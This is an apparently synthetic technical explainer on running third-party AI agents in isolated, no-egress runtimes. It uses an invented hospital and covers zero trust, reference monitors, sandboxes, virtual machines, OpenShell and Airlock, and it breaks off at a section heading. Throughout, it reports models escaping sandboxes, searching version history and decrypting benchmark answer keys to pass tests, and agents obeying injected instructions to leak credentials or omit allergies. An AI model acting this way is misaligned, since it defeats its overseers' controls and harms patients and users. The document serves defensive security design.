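# Isolating third-party AI agents in local runtimes without network egress, and why isolation also needs detection

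## Third-party agents on an organisation's own machines, and what isolation is for

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read and write files and call other services over many steps. A third-party agent is one whose code, model or both come from a supplier outside the organisation that runs it. An organisation may want to use such an agent on data it cannot give the supplier, such as medical records or legal files. One way to do this is to run the agent on the organisation's own machines, inside a software environment (a runtime) with no permitted route to any outside network, and to check each of the agent's requests before anything acts on it. Egress is traffic that leaves a runtime, so this kind of environment is called a no-egress runtime.

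An invented hospital buys an agent to help with referrals, which arrive as letters from family doctors and other hospitals. The agent opens each letter, finds the patient in the hospital's record system, reads the relevant history and writes a one-page summary for the consultant who will see the patient. The vendor supplies the program and the model, and the hospital, as the deploying organisation, runs both on its own servers without an internet connection. This use is plausible. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists healthcare agents that monitor chronic conditions, handle follow-ups with patients and take notes for clinicians.

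### How an agent differs from ordinary vendor software

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop it describes closely matches that of the hospital's agent. An event, here the arrival of a letter, starts a run. The vendor's program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored memory and the request, and passes the prompt to the model. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, such as a query to the record system for a name and date of birth, the program executes the call, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a maximum number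 of steps.

The hospital already runs plenty of outside software, such as a document converter. The converter's programmers fixed in advance which files it opens and what it does with them, so a trial on a few hundred letters is decent evidence of how it will handle the next one. Nobody fixed the agent's steps in advance. Pirch and colleagues make this point about "skills", packages of instructions that third parties publish for agents. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model picks the tools at run time, so the same skill can produce different calls in a different context or with a different model. The same trial is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent will handle the next letter, and almost no evidence of how it will handle a letter written to mislead it.

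That possibility comes from a second difference. The converter treats a letter as material to convert, whereas the agent's model receives the letter, the vendor's standing instructions and the hospital's request as one stream of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) explanation that a language model has no internal division between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that the model predicts.

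Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in the agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker types the request, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will later read. The indirect form is the natural worry for the hospital, since anyone who can send a referral letter can put text in front of the agent, including text too faint for a clinician to notice. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's warning, describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. Chhabra and colleagues note that ambiguous wording can also override an agent's instructions by accident, without any attacker. For example, a family doctor might write "please disregard my earlier letter" for the consultant to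 read, and an agent might drop the earlier letter's contents from the summary.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by sending the command and the data separately. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that the current defences (detecting suspicious text, training models to rank instructions above data, marking which text is data) all try to add one. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can steer into misusing its real authority.

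Reported attack success rates vary widely. Chhabra and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that beat eight defences against indirect injection 50% of the time. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, gives rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The difference between the two results is a poor measure of progress, because they come from different tests and Anthropic is reporting on its own model. But even the lower figures should concern a hospital that cannot stop a determined sender from writing again. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system cannot tolerate the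 remaining risk. Isolation is a way to reduce the impact.

### What can go wrong, and for whom

Hostile text is one of three sources of trouble that the hospital has to plan for.

The risk can also come from the supplier. The vendor may be dishonest or, more plausibly, an intruder may have altered the vendor's code, model or updates before they reached the hospital. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Attackers are therefore already using this route, but the count is weak evidence of how often a hospital would face the problem, because an open marketplace of skills is much more loosely controlled than a vendor under contract.

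The third source, the model's own misbehaviour, requires no attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox (a runtime that limits which files, processes, devices and networks the code inside can reach) to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic adds that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones err less but find more unexpected routes around restrictions, so greater capability does not simply reduce the risk. At the hospital, the misbehaviour could be as ordinary as the agent failing to find a patient under a misspelt name, opening the records of several near matches, and mixing two patients' histories in one summary.

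Anthropic's list of risks has "user misuse" where this one has the supplier, which makes sense because Anthropic supplies its own agents. The hospital's staff are still a risk, mostly because an attacker can act through them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine set-up steps but included an instruction to read a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. According to Anthropic, its model-level defences judge actions against what the user wants, so they detect nothing unusual when the user types the instruction.

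Security engineers usually divide the damage into three categories. Confidentiality fails if patient records reach the vendor, an outsider or a member of staff with no reason to see them. Integrity fails if the agent alters a record, or if a summary omits an allergy. Availability fails if the agent deletes or locks files, or fills the server's storage. Cutting network access helps confidentiality most. It also prevents an outside attacker from controlling a compromised agent in real time, but it does very little to keep summaries accurate.

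The hospital has to rely on its own hardware, its administrators and the component that checks the agent's requests, but it does not rely on the vendor's program, the model, the letters or anything the agent writes.

### Zero trust

Zero trust is the practice of trusting no request by default. A standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes the older practice as defence of a perimeter. Once past the firewall, a user could reach a broad collection of systems, and an intruder could do the same and move from machine to machine. Under zero trust, being inside the network is not grounds for access. The organisation assumes that an attacker is already present and aims to decide each request separately, granting only the least privilege that the task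 needs.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. A policy enforcement point sits in the path between the requester and the resource, and opens or closes that path accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by configuring the enforcement point and issuing any credential the session needs.

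In the hospital, the agent might ask to read the record of the patient named in today's letter. A gateway in front of the record system holds the request and passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks which agent is asking, which job it is doing, whether that job concerns this patient and whether anything about the server looks wrong. If the request passes these checks, the administrator opens a connection for that record and closes it when the job ends. A request for the next patient's record goes through the same process again.

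Rose and colleagues explain the reason for such fine grain with an airport analogy. Passengers go through one checkpoint to reach the gates, and everyone in the gate area is trusted to the level of that checkpoint. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint can't apply further policy to people who have passed it, so the remedy is to shrink the zone and move the checks closer to whatever needs protection. A hospital that vetted the vendor once and then gave its agent an account with access to every record would have created a large implicit trust zone.

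NIST mainly had employees and their devices in mind. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that agents need the same treatment at a smaller scale, with each action authorised according to the agent's task and what it has already accessed. One reason is that an agent with a database connection and an outbound path can read a table and send it away before controls tuned to human behaviour have finished sampling. Silverlock also warns against the common shortcut of treating a prompt instruction such as "do not access production" as a control. The instruction may shape the agent's behaviour, but later text can undo it.

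The no-egress design differs from the NIST model in two respects. Rose and colleagues describe sandboxes mainly as a way to protect a vetted application from a possibly compromised machine, whereas the hospital wants to protect its machines from the application. They also consider it disproportionately restrictive in most cases to cut a resource off from all network access and allow its use only through a connected terminal. The hospital accepts a similar restriction for the agent's runtime because the data is sensitive and the job is narrow. An agent that needed to search the web could not run this way.

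The people who set out zero trust also acknowledged that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever those credentials permit. For example, an intruder with a human resources employee's account and computer can read the employee database. They warned of a similar risk with automated security software, where an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task for them. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on shared scientific supercomputers, calls an agent tricked in this way a "hijacked authorized agent". Its credentials are genuine and its permissions are in order, so it passes identity checks. The paper concludes that zero trust as organisations now deploy it is necessary but insufficient for agents, because it establishes who is making a request but not whether the action still serves the task.

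### The reference monitor

Zero trust covers where to put the checks, but the requirements a check must meet before anyone should depend on it come from an older idea. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences put a barrier around the machine and its users. Anderson's panel considered a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs. A barrier around the whole system doesn't help against him. The hospital's agent is in much the same position as this user.

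The panel proposed the reference monitor, in which a mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. The mechanism has to meet three requirements.

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can grant itself anything.
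- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. It suspended its memory checks while most of the operating system was running, which broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have broken the third, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had already broken into it in penetration exercises. Anderson was also sceptical of such exercises as proof of safety, because when testers fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

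The requirements rule out using the agent's own model to enforce the boundary, because a language model is far too large to analyse completely and the text it reads can change its behaviour. The vendor's program around the model is also a doubtful choice. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code also controlled file access. A separate supervisor outside the agent's reach should compare requests with policy, hold the credentials and keep the logs.

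It also matters who builds the supervisor. Anderson observed that when a manufacturer maintains the software, the customer cannot guarantee that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls. The study recommended gathering the security functions into a few modules produced by trusted people. For the hospital, this means the vendor may supply the agent but should not supply the supervisor.

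The vendor's program and its tools run inside a sandbox, which may be anything from a restricted process to a separate virtual machine. The model runs in the same sandbox or on another of the hospital's servers. The sandbox has a single local connection, to the supervisor. Through the supervisor, the agent may read the letters, query the record system for the current patient, and place summaries in a folder. A consultant then reads the summary and acts on it. The logs go to storage that the agent can neither read nor change. The boundary is the line between what the agent can reach and everything else, together with the controls that enforce it.

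### Containment and detection

Apart from the logs, everything in that arrangement so far is containment, which limits what the agent can do, whatever the agent or its attacker intends. Detection means recognising from telemetry that the agent is misbehaving, whether or not the boundary has held. Telemetry here means the records of commands, file accesses, network requests and model calls.

Anthropic argues for building containment first, based on its experience with supervision. When its coding agent asked users to approve each step, they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The automated classifier it built to take over many of these approvals still misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its instructions. A blocked network path stops all traffic that must use it, whether the cause is a careless employee, a poisoned letter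 or an inventive model. The argument seems sound but incomplete. For the hospital, an agent with no route out is a much better protection against bulk theft of records than any monitor that tries to spot theft in progress, but some data may still leak through a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant for communication, such as timing or system load.

A boundary enforces only the rules it is given. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led its desktop agent to upload a user's other files to an attacker's account, through an address that the network rules had to allow. The sandbox, in the company's words, "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". A no-egress runtime would have stopped that upload, but it would not have stopped the agent from following the instructions. Li and colleagues say that sandboxing offers limited protection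 against a hijacked agent because the agent needs files, tools and a network to do its work. The hospital has removed the outside network, but the agent still has files and tools.

An agent can cause harm even when the isolation boundary holds. Suppose a referral letter contains a faint line of text instructing the reader to leave out any allergy to penicillin. The agent opens the letter, reads the right patient's record and writes a summary to the right folder, all of which it is permitted to do. No traffic leaves the building, and the supervisor's log shows three authorised requests. The consultant receives a normal-looking summary with the allergy missing. To find the fault, a person or a program has to compare the summary with the record or notice the line in the letter, and neither task is part of containment.

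The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, accordingly calls on organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents. The two aims can conflict. When companies evaluated Anthropic's desktop agent, which at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches programs for signs of attack, could not monitor the agent. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

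## Separating the agent's programs from the host machine

The virtual machine around Anthropic's desktop agent is one of several ways to separate an agent's programs from the host, the computer they run on. These methods differ mainly in how much of the host's software the agent can reach.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the memory, disks and network devices. An ordinary program can use them only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do something such as open a file. The kernel can also read and change the memory of every program that runs on it, so an agent that takes over the kernel can read or alter other programs' data and switch off any restriction the kernel enforces. Isolation therefore depends heavily on which kernel handles the agent's system calls and what else runs on that kernel.

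### Rules on a process

The lightest option is to run the agent as an ordinary process on the host and have the host's kernel restrict it. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process may read or write and, on newer kernels, which network ports it may use. Seccomp filters system calls, so the kernel refuses any the agent doesn't need. Namespaces change what a process can see. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a namespace as a wrapper around one kernel resource, such as the list of running programs, that shows the processes inside a private version of it. For the hospital's agent, Landlock could allow reading from the folder of letters and writing to the folder of summaries, and a namespace could hide the server's other processes.

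Wang and Zheng (2026) describe *Sandlock*, a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp for the short commands that coding agents run on developers' computers. The kernel alone enforces rules that are fixed before the program starts, such as "read only this folder". If a rule depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to a supervising process. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself from that copy, so the program can't substitute a different address after the check.

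This kind of sandbox slows programs very little. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and the database Redis ran as fast inside it as outside. But the agent still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw can be enough for it to escape. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, their supervisor and the program that starts the sandbox are all sound, and they exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the threats they address. They also say that their limits on memory and the number of processes, which the supervisor enforces by counting requests, are good enough for buggy code, but they consider the kernel's own resource limits (cgroups) stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

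The protection also depends on the host's kernel version, because newer kernels support more Landlock rules. Sandlock does not start on Linux kernels older than 6.12. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, lets the operator choose how to handle older kernels. According to NVIDIA, a best-effort mode applies whatever Landlock rules the host supports, and a hard-requirement mode stops if the necessary ones are missing. A hospital with old servers should choose the hard requirement, since best effort could leave the agent with fewer restrictions than the administrators believe it has.

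Sandlock can also split a task into stages and confine each one differently. Wang and Zheng suggest this as a defence against prompt injection, where only stages that never read untrusted text get network access. The hospital could have one process extract the patient's name, date of birth and reason for referral from the letter, and another query the record system. A hidden instruction in the letter would then reach only a process with no network or record access to misuse. But the summary has to draw on both the letter and the record, so some stage must eventually read both or work from whatever the first stage passed along.

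### Containers

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and starts it in its own set of namespaces, usually with a seccomp filter and cgroup limits. From the inside, the container looks like a separate computer, so the vendor can ship the agent as one package and expect it to behave the same on any server. The program normally runs at close to full speed.

A container shares the host's kernel, though. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* states that a kernel vulnerability bypasses all the controls of such a sandbox, and it describes the default settings as permissive. An administrator can also weaken a container's isolation through its settings, without any software flaw, for instance by granting it extra privileges to get an awkward program working.

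*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models inside a container could read a file on the host. Each of the 18 tasks used a container with a different known weakness. In the original March 2026 paper, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, but neither succeeded at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. An update reports that Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once.

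These rates don't measure how likely an agent is to break out of a well-maintained container, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape, and ran no monitoring that might have interrupted them. The newer models could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests, so part of the improvement may come from longer attempts. Still, an organisation can no longer assume that an agent will lack the skill to exploit a known flaw that someone forgot to patch. It has to choose the boundary as if a capable attacker were already inside, and keep that boundary patched and correctly configured, since defenders already knew about every weakness in the test.

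Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite NCSC guidance that recommends using at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need. Their experiments support the warning about containers more directly than the recommendation to use virtual machines, because the tests didn't cover escapes from virtual machines.

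### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor keeps the container format but places a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel is itself an ordinary program (engineers call it a user-space kernel). It answers most of the agent's system calls on its own and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel. To escape, the agent would normally have to find a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

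Intercepting system calls takes time, and a program that relies on unusual kernel behaviour may not work. Wang and Zheng mention both problems, particularly for the tools programmers use to build software. The gVisor project (2026) says its compatibility has improved significantly over the last few years and that agent programs are well within what it can run. As a demonstration, the project sandboxed three agents that can browse the web and confer with one another, along with their tools. Neither account is neutral, since Wang and Zheng are presenting a competing tool and the gVisor project is describing its own. The hospital can check this easily by running the vendor's agent under gVisor on some old letters.

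A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, running on virtual hardware. The hypervisor, a layer of software, uses processor features to separate the virtual machine's memory from the host's, and a program on the host supplies the virtual disk and network card. An agent that takes over its kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual devices, or a careless configuration, such as a shared folder that exposes too much of the host.

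Amazon's Firecracker is a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with very few virtual devices. It starts quickly and gives the agent less host software to attack. A full virtual machine imitates an ordinary computer more completely, so it can run more kinds of software, but it takes longer to start, uses more memory and exposes more code to attack. Both need a processor that supports virtualisation and an operator who keeps the kernels inside them up to date.

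*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from virtual machines as well as containers by exploiting misconfigurations and bugs. It also cites published vulnerabilities in gVisor's networking code. With a stronger boundary, more parts have to fail before an agent can escape, but someone still has to maintain each part.

### Confidential virtual machines

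In an ordinary virtual machine, the host's kernel and hypervisor can read everything inside. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the memory and internal state so that even software in full control of the host cannot read or change them. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version of this technology. It usually comes with attestation, in which the platform signs a report of the software the virtual machine started with. Another party can check the report before handing over any secrets. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation does not show that an agent is honest, or that the reported software has remained uncompromised since the report was made.

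Organisations mostly use confidential virtual machines to run private work on someone else's computers. The hospital, however, owns the host and distrusts the vendor's agent running on it. A confidential virtual machine would do little to contain the agent, which would still interact with a hypervisor and some virtual devices, as it would in an ordinary virtual machine. The added protection would mostly stop the hospital's own administrators from inspecting the agent.

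Virtual machines are more useful for protecting the supervisor. If the supervisor runs on the same kernel as the agent, an agent that takes over that kernel can approve its own requests, take the credentials and rewrite the record. This violates Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper-proof. Running the two in separate virtual machines gives each its own kernel, so the supervisor's stays intact even if the agent takes over its own. To reach the supervisor, the agent would then have to break the hypervisor or exploit a flaw in how the supervisor handles the messages it receives. Separate containers don't provide this protection, because they share the host's kernel.

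### OpenShell

OpenShell, for example, divides the work among four main components, according to Abdollahi and colleagues, who used version 0.1.2. Administrators and users deal only with the gateway, where they create an agent, set its policies and supply credentials. A compute driver then sets up the sandbox and a supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. Inside the sandbox, the broker, a small unprivileged program, starts the agent and applies the Landlock rules to it.

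Suppose the agent in the hospital needs to query the record system and makes an ordinary system call to open a connection. Seccomp intercepts the call, and the broker forwards the request to the supervisor, which checks it against the policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential, opens the connection itself and relays the data, so the agent never connects to the record system directly.

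The broker runs alongside the agent, so a capable agent might take it over. The agent could then send false requests, but it could not approve them, and the only network path would still lead to the supervisor. Files are less well protected because Landlock restricts the agent but not the broker. An agent that controlled the broker could reach any file the container exposes.

NVIDIA's own pages differ somewhat from this description. *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox and starts the agent as a restricted child process, whereas the product page describes enforcement outside the agent workload. The two pages may refer to different versions, or "outside" may mean only that the supervisor is a separate process. The supervisor has its own kernel only if it runs in a separate virtual machine or on a separate computer, so the hospital would have to find out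 which arrangement its installed version uses.

OpenShell fixes the restrictions on files and processes when a sandbox starts, and changing them means creating a new sandbox. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent is running, and if an update fails, the supervisor continues with the last configuration that worked. NVIDIA offers a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within limits the operator has defined. If the permissions exceed those limits, the prover produces an example of an action that does so. This could catch an administrator's mistake, such as a rule that was meant to allow only reading but also allows deletion. It cannot check whether the limits are sensible or whether the sandbox enforces them. OpenShell is still new, and in the notes that accompany the download, NVIDIA writes that it is still building towards deployments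 shared by many teams in a company and tells users to "expect rough edges".

### Airlock

Airlock, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts OpenShell's supervisor and the agent in separate confidential virtual machines. The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and the broker. The other, the Airlock machine, contains the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver.

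The agent's machine cannot use a disk or network card directly. It has one virtual device for messages and another for files, and both lead to the Airlock machine. When the agent opens a letter, its kernel puts the request into memory that only the two virtual machines share. The Airlock machine checks the request against the file policy, reads the disk and returns the contents. Modified firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host or any other virtual machine, and nobody can change that rule while the machines are running. Abdollahi and colleagues call the component that handles files a reference monitor. This monitor comes closer to Anderson's second requirement than OpenShell's Landlock rules do, because it checks file requests from every program in the agent's machine, including the broker.

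The design is meant to withstand an agent that completely controls its own kernel. Such an agent could send any request, but each one would still go through the checks in the Airlock machine. The researchers also consider an agent that has taken over the host. It might find another way onto a network from there, but it still could not read the credentials in the Airlock machine. The confidential-computing hardware protects memory but not the disk, so a hospital would have to encrypt its stored letters and records separately to keep them from a compromised host.

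Abdollahi and colleagues have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. They also assume that the user has chosen the right policies and that a trustworthy party checks the attestation. The Airlock machine contains the supervisor, the policy checks and the software behind the two devices, and it runs a full Linux kernel. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and this is far larger. Airlock's advantage is that the agent can reach this code only through two devices and some firmware, which exposes much less to an attacker than the hundreds of system calls an ordinary kernel offers. Defenders also have fewer places to examine, although a flaw in either device's software could still expose the supervisor.

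Airlock's stated exclusions include physical attacks, denial of service, errors in the agent's output, and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. Airlock also does not remove every covert channel. For example, an agent working with a compromised host can still pass information through the timing of certain operations.

The researchers measured how much Airlock slowed the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, running each task six times with Airlock and six times without it. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%. Work on the machine itself, excluding the model and remote services, took 33% longer, but users would notice less of this because waiting for the model took over 70% of the total time. Recording the agent's operations in a tamper-proof log brought the average to 95.0 seconds.

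Separate tests of the two devices gave more varied results. Very short messages travelled slightly faster between the virtual machines than between two programs in a single virtual machine, but the rate for large transfers fell by 51–70%. File operations lost at most 14% of their speed, except for small writes that had to be saved to disk immediately, which took about two and a half times as long. The hospital's agent mostly handles letters of a page or two, so slow bulk transfers would hardly affect it. An agent that processed large sets of medical scans might be noticeably slower.

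The 7% overhead comes from moving the supervisor into a second confidential virtual machine. It excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison system already ran OpenShell inside one such machine. The measurements also seem fairly noisy, since the agent took a different number of steps from run to run and the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock. No commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was available at the time, so the researchers measured performance on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They expect the overhead to be lower on real hardware, but nobody has measured it yet.

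The hospital therefore could not simply buy Airlock. The paper names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors as suitable platforms, while versions for AMD and Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. The paper also mentions Sentry, a different approach that NVIDIA is pursuing, which runs the supervisor's checks on a separate processor attached to the server's network card. Anyone with a spare server could take the simpler measure of running the supervisor on a different physical computer from the agent. An agent that took over its own host would then still have to cross a network connection to reach the supervisor's kernel, provided that the network gave it no other route to the hospital's systems.

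### Grading and choosing a boundary

People use the word "sandbox" for anything from a folder setting to a separate computer, which makes sandboxes hard to compare. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open proposal by the developer georgebuilds for scoring agent sandboxes, offers a scale for how firmly a restriction is enforced.

A score of 0 means there is no enforcement. A score of 1 means cooperative enforcement, which works only if the agent complies. One example is a setting for sending web traffic through a filter, because a program can ignore the setting and connect directly. The lecture slides from UT Austin describe a similar case, tools that give each project its own set of Python packages, as "convenience, not confinement". At 2, separate software enforces the rule and the agent cannot bypass it from inside, although the operator can change it. At 3, the kernel enforces the rule and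 nobody can loosen it during the session. A score of 4 is structural, meaning that the resource or the path to it does not exist inside the sandbox. For example, a sandbox without a network device scores 4 for network access because the agent has nothing to connect through.

A product receives a separate score for each of seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. The fuller scoring text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds two rules. If the agent has a built-in way to bypass a restriction, the score for that restriction drops to 1. And a control that depends on the sandbox's separation from the host cannot score higher than that separation, because an agent that escapes the sandbox also escapes the control. Controls that run outside the sandbox, such as an external store of credentials, can score higher, which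 is another reason to keep the supervisor out of the agent's sandbox.

The table sets the taxonomy's scores for separation from the host beside the approximate start-up times that Wang and Zheng give.

| Boundary | Start-up time (Wang and Zheng) | Strength (*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*) |
|---|---|---|
| Process with Landlock and seccomp | 6 ms (Sandlock) | 3 |
| Container with namespaces and cgroups only | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | 2 |
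| gVisor | 200 ms | 3 |
| MicroVM | 100 ms (Firecracker) | 4 |
| Confidential virtual machine | no figure | 4 |

The scores are fairly coarse. A process under Landlock and seccomp gets the same 3 as gVisor, although gVisor puts an extra kernel between the agent and the host. A microVM and a sandbox with no network device both get a 4, but they offer different kinds of assurance, because the microVM relies on a hypervisor that may have bugs, while a missing device has none. The scores for individual products are even weaker evidence. In the TechRadar opinion piece *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of the software company Coder dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and notes that its contributors inferred nearly all of the product scores from documentation, without hands-on testing. The scale seems most useful for finding the weak layer in a planned system.

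Start-up time should rarely determine which sandbox an organisation like the hospital chooses. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers whose agents may run dozens of commands a minute, which makes a delay of 300 milliseconds annoying. The hospital's agent needs only one sandbox per letter. If a letter takes about as long as the tasks in the Airlock tests, 300 milliseconds is less than half a per cent of the total time. The microVM in the table also starts faster than the container.

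A fresh virtual machine for each letter therefore seems practical. The hospital can also delete the machine afterwards, along with anything a hostile letter caused the agent to install. Files that the agent wrote to a shared folder would survive, so the summary folder should accept only plain documents, not files that another computer might run.

Inside the virtual machine, the hospital can still use a container, Landlock and seccomp, as the NCSC guidance suggests. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey of the available tools, similarly favours nested layers, with gVisor inside a managed container cluster and monitoring throughout. Extra layers help most when a single flaw cannot defeat several of them. Landlock, seccomp and the container all rely on the same kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat all three, while the virtual machine's isolation relies on the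 hypervisor. If the hospital has to choose between adding a fourth restriction inside the agent's virtual machine and moving the supervisor out of it, moving the supervisor would probably help more.

Strong separation from the host also does not secure the other layers. The taxonomy's author thinks the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and says it gives a false sense of security. E2B, a commercial service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for separation from the host and 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secret the operator places in its environment. An agent in that position can steal data without escaping, by sending the secrets out over the network connection it already has.

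## Blocking network traffic out of the runtime

Network traffic needs separate rules from those that isolate the agent from the host. The hospital's agent has to query the record system for each letter, so the simplest option, cutting every connection, won't work. The usual solution is default deny, which blocks all traffic out of the sandbox unless a written rule permits it.

### The path of one request

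After opening a letter, the agent might request the patient's history from the record system. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how OpenShell handles such a request.

OpenShell gives the sandbox its own network namespace and joins it to the host with a virtual cable. The cable leads to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The agent's program can connect only to this proxy, even if it ignores its proxy settings.

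Anthropic's deployment guide for its coding agent describes a stricter version, in which the container has no network and can reach a proxy on the host only through a Unix socket, a local channel between programs on the same machine. Direct connections and name lookups fail inside the container. A microVM can do the same with a virtual socket in place of a network card. In a cloud, the operator can put the agent on a private network with no internet gateway and have the firewall block all traffic except to the proxy.

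The proxy checks the policy for a rule that matches the connection's destination name, port and calling program. The kernel identifies the program, so a program can't just claim to be another one. The proxy also takes a fingerprint (a hash) of the program's file the first time the program connects, and refuses later connections if the file has changed. The hospital could therefore let the vendor's record-lookup tool reach the record system while refusing a script the agent has just written. However, the fingerprint can't show whether someone altered the file before the program's first connection. And if a permitted program runs any command the agent gives it, the agent effectively gets that program's permission.

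By default, OpenShell's inspection stops there and the proxy relays whatever follows. To allow reading a record but not deleting one, the administrator must turn on request inspection, which checks each request's method (read, write, delete) and path. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate, which OpenShell adds to the sandbox's trusted list, then reads the request and encrypts it again for the record system.

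Even with inspection on, the default setting is "audit", which logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. NVIDIA intends this setting for testing the rules before switching to "enforce", which blocks the request. That is sensible if the hospital tests with invented letters. But if it forgets to switch to "enforce" afterwards, forbidden requests will still go through, however carefully it wrote the rules.

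Once the policy allows the connection, the proxy looks up the destination's IP address. It refuses any internal address that the policy hasn't declared, because otherwise whoever controls a permitted outside domain name could point it at one of the hospital's own machines. The record system is internal, so the administrator has to declare its exact name. If the address passes this check, the proxy forwards the request. When the proxy refuses a connection, it logs the destination, port, program and reason, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026).

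The hospital also needs to know which parts of the agent take this path. Anthropic's built-in sandbox for its coding agent covers only shell commands. The agent's web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict it. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default. These choices may suit a developer who is watching the screen, but the hospital should put the whole agent inside the boundary and have it stop if the boundary is missing.

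### Name lookups, package proxies and internal services

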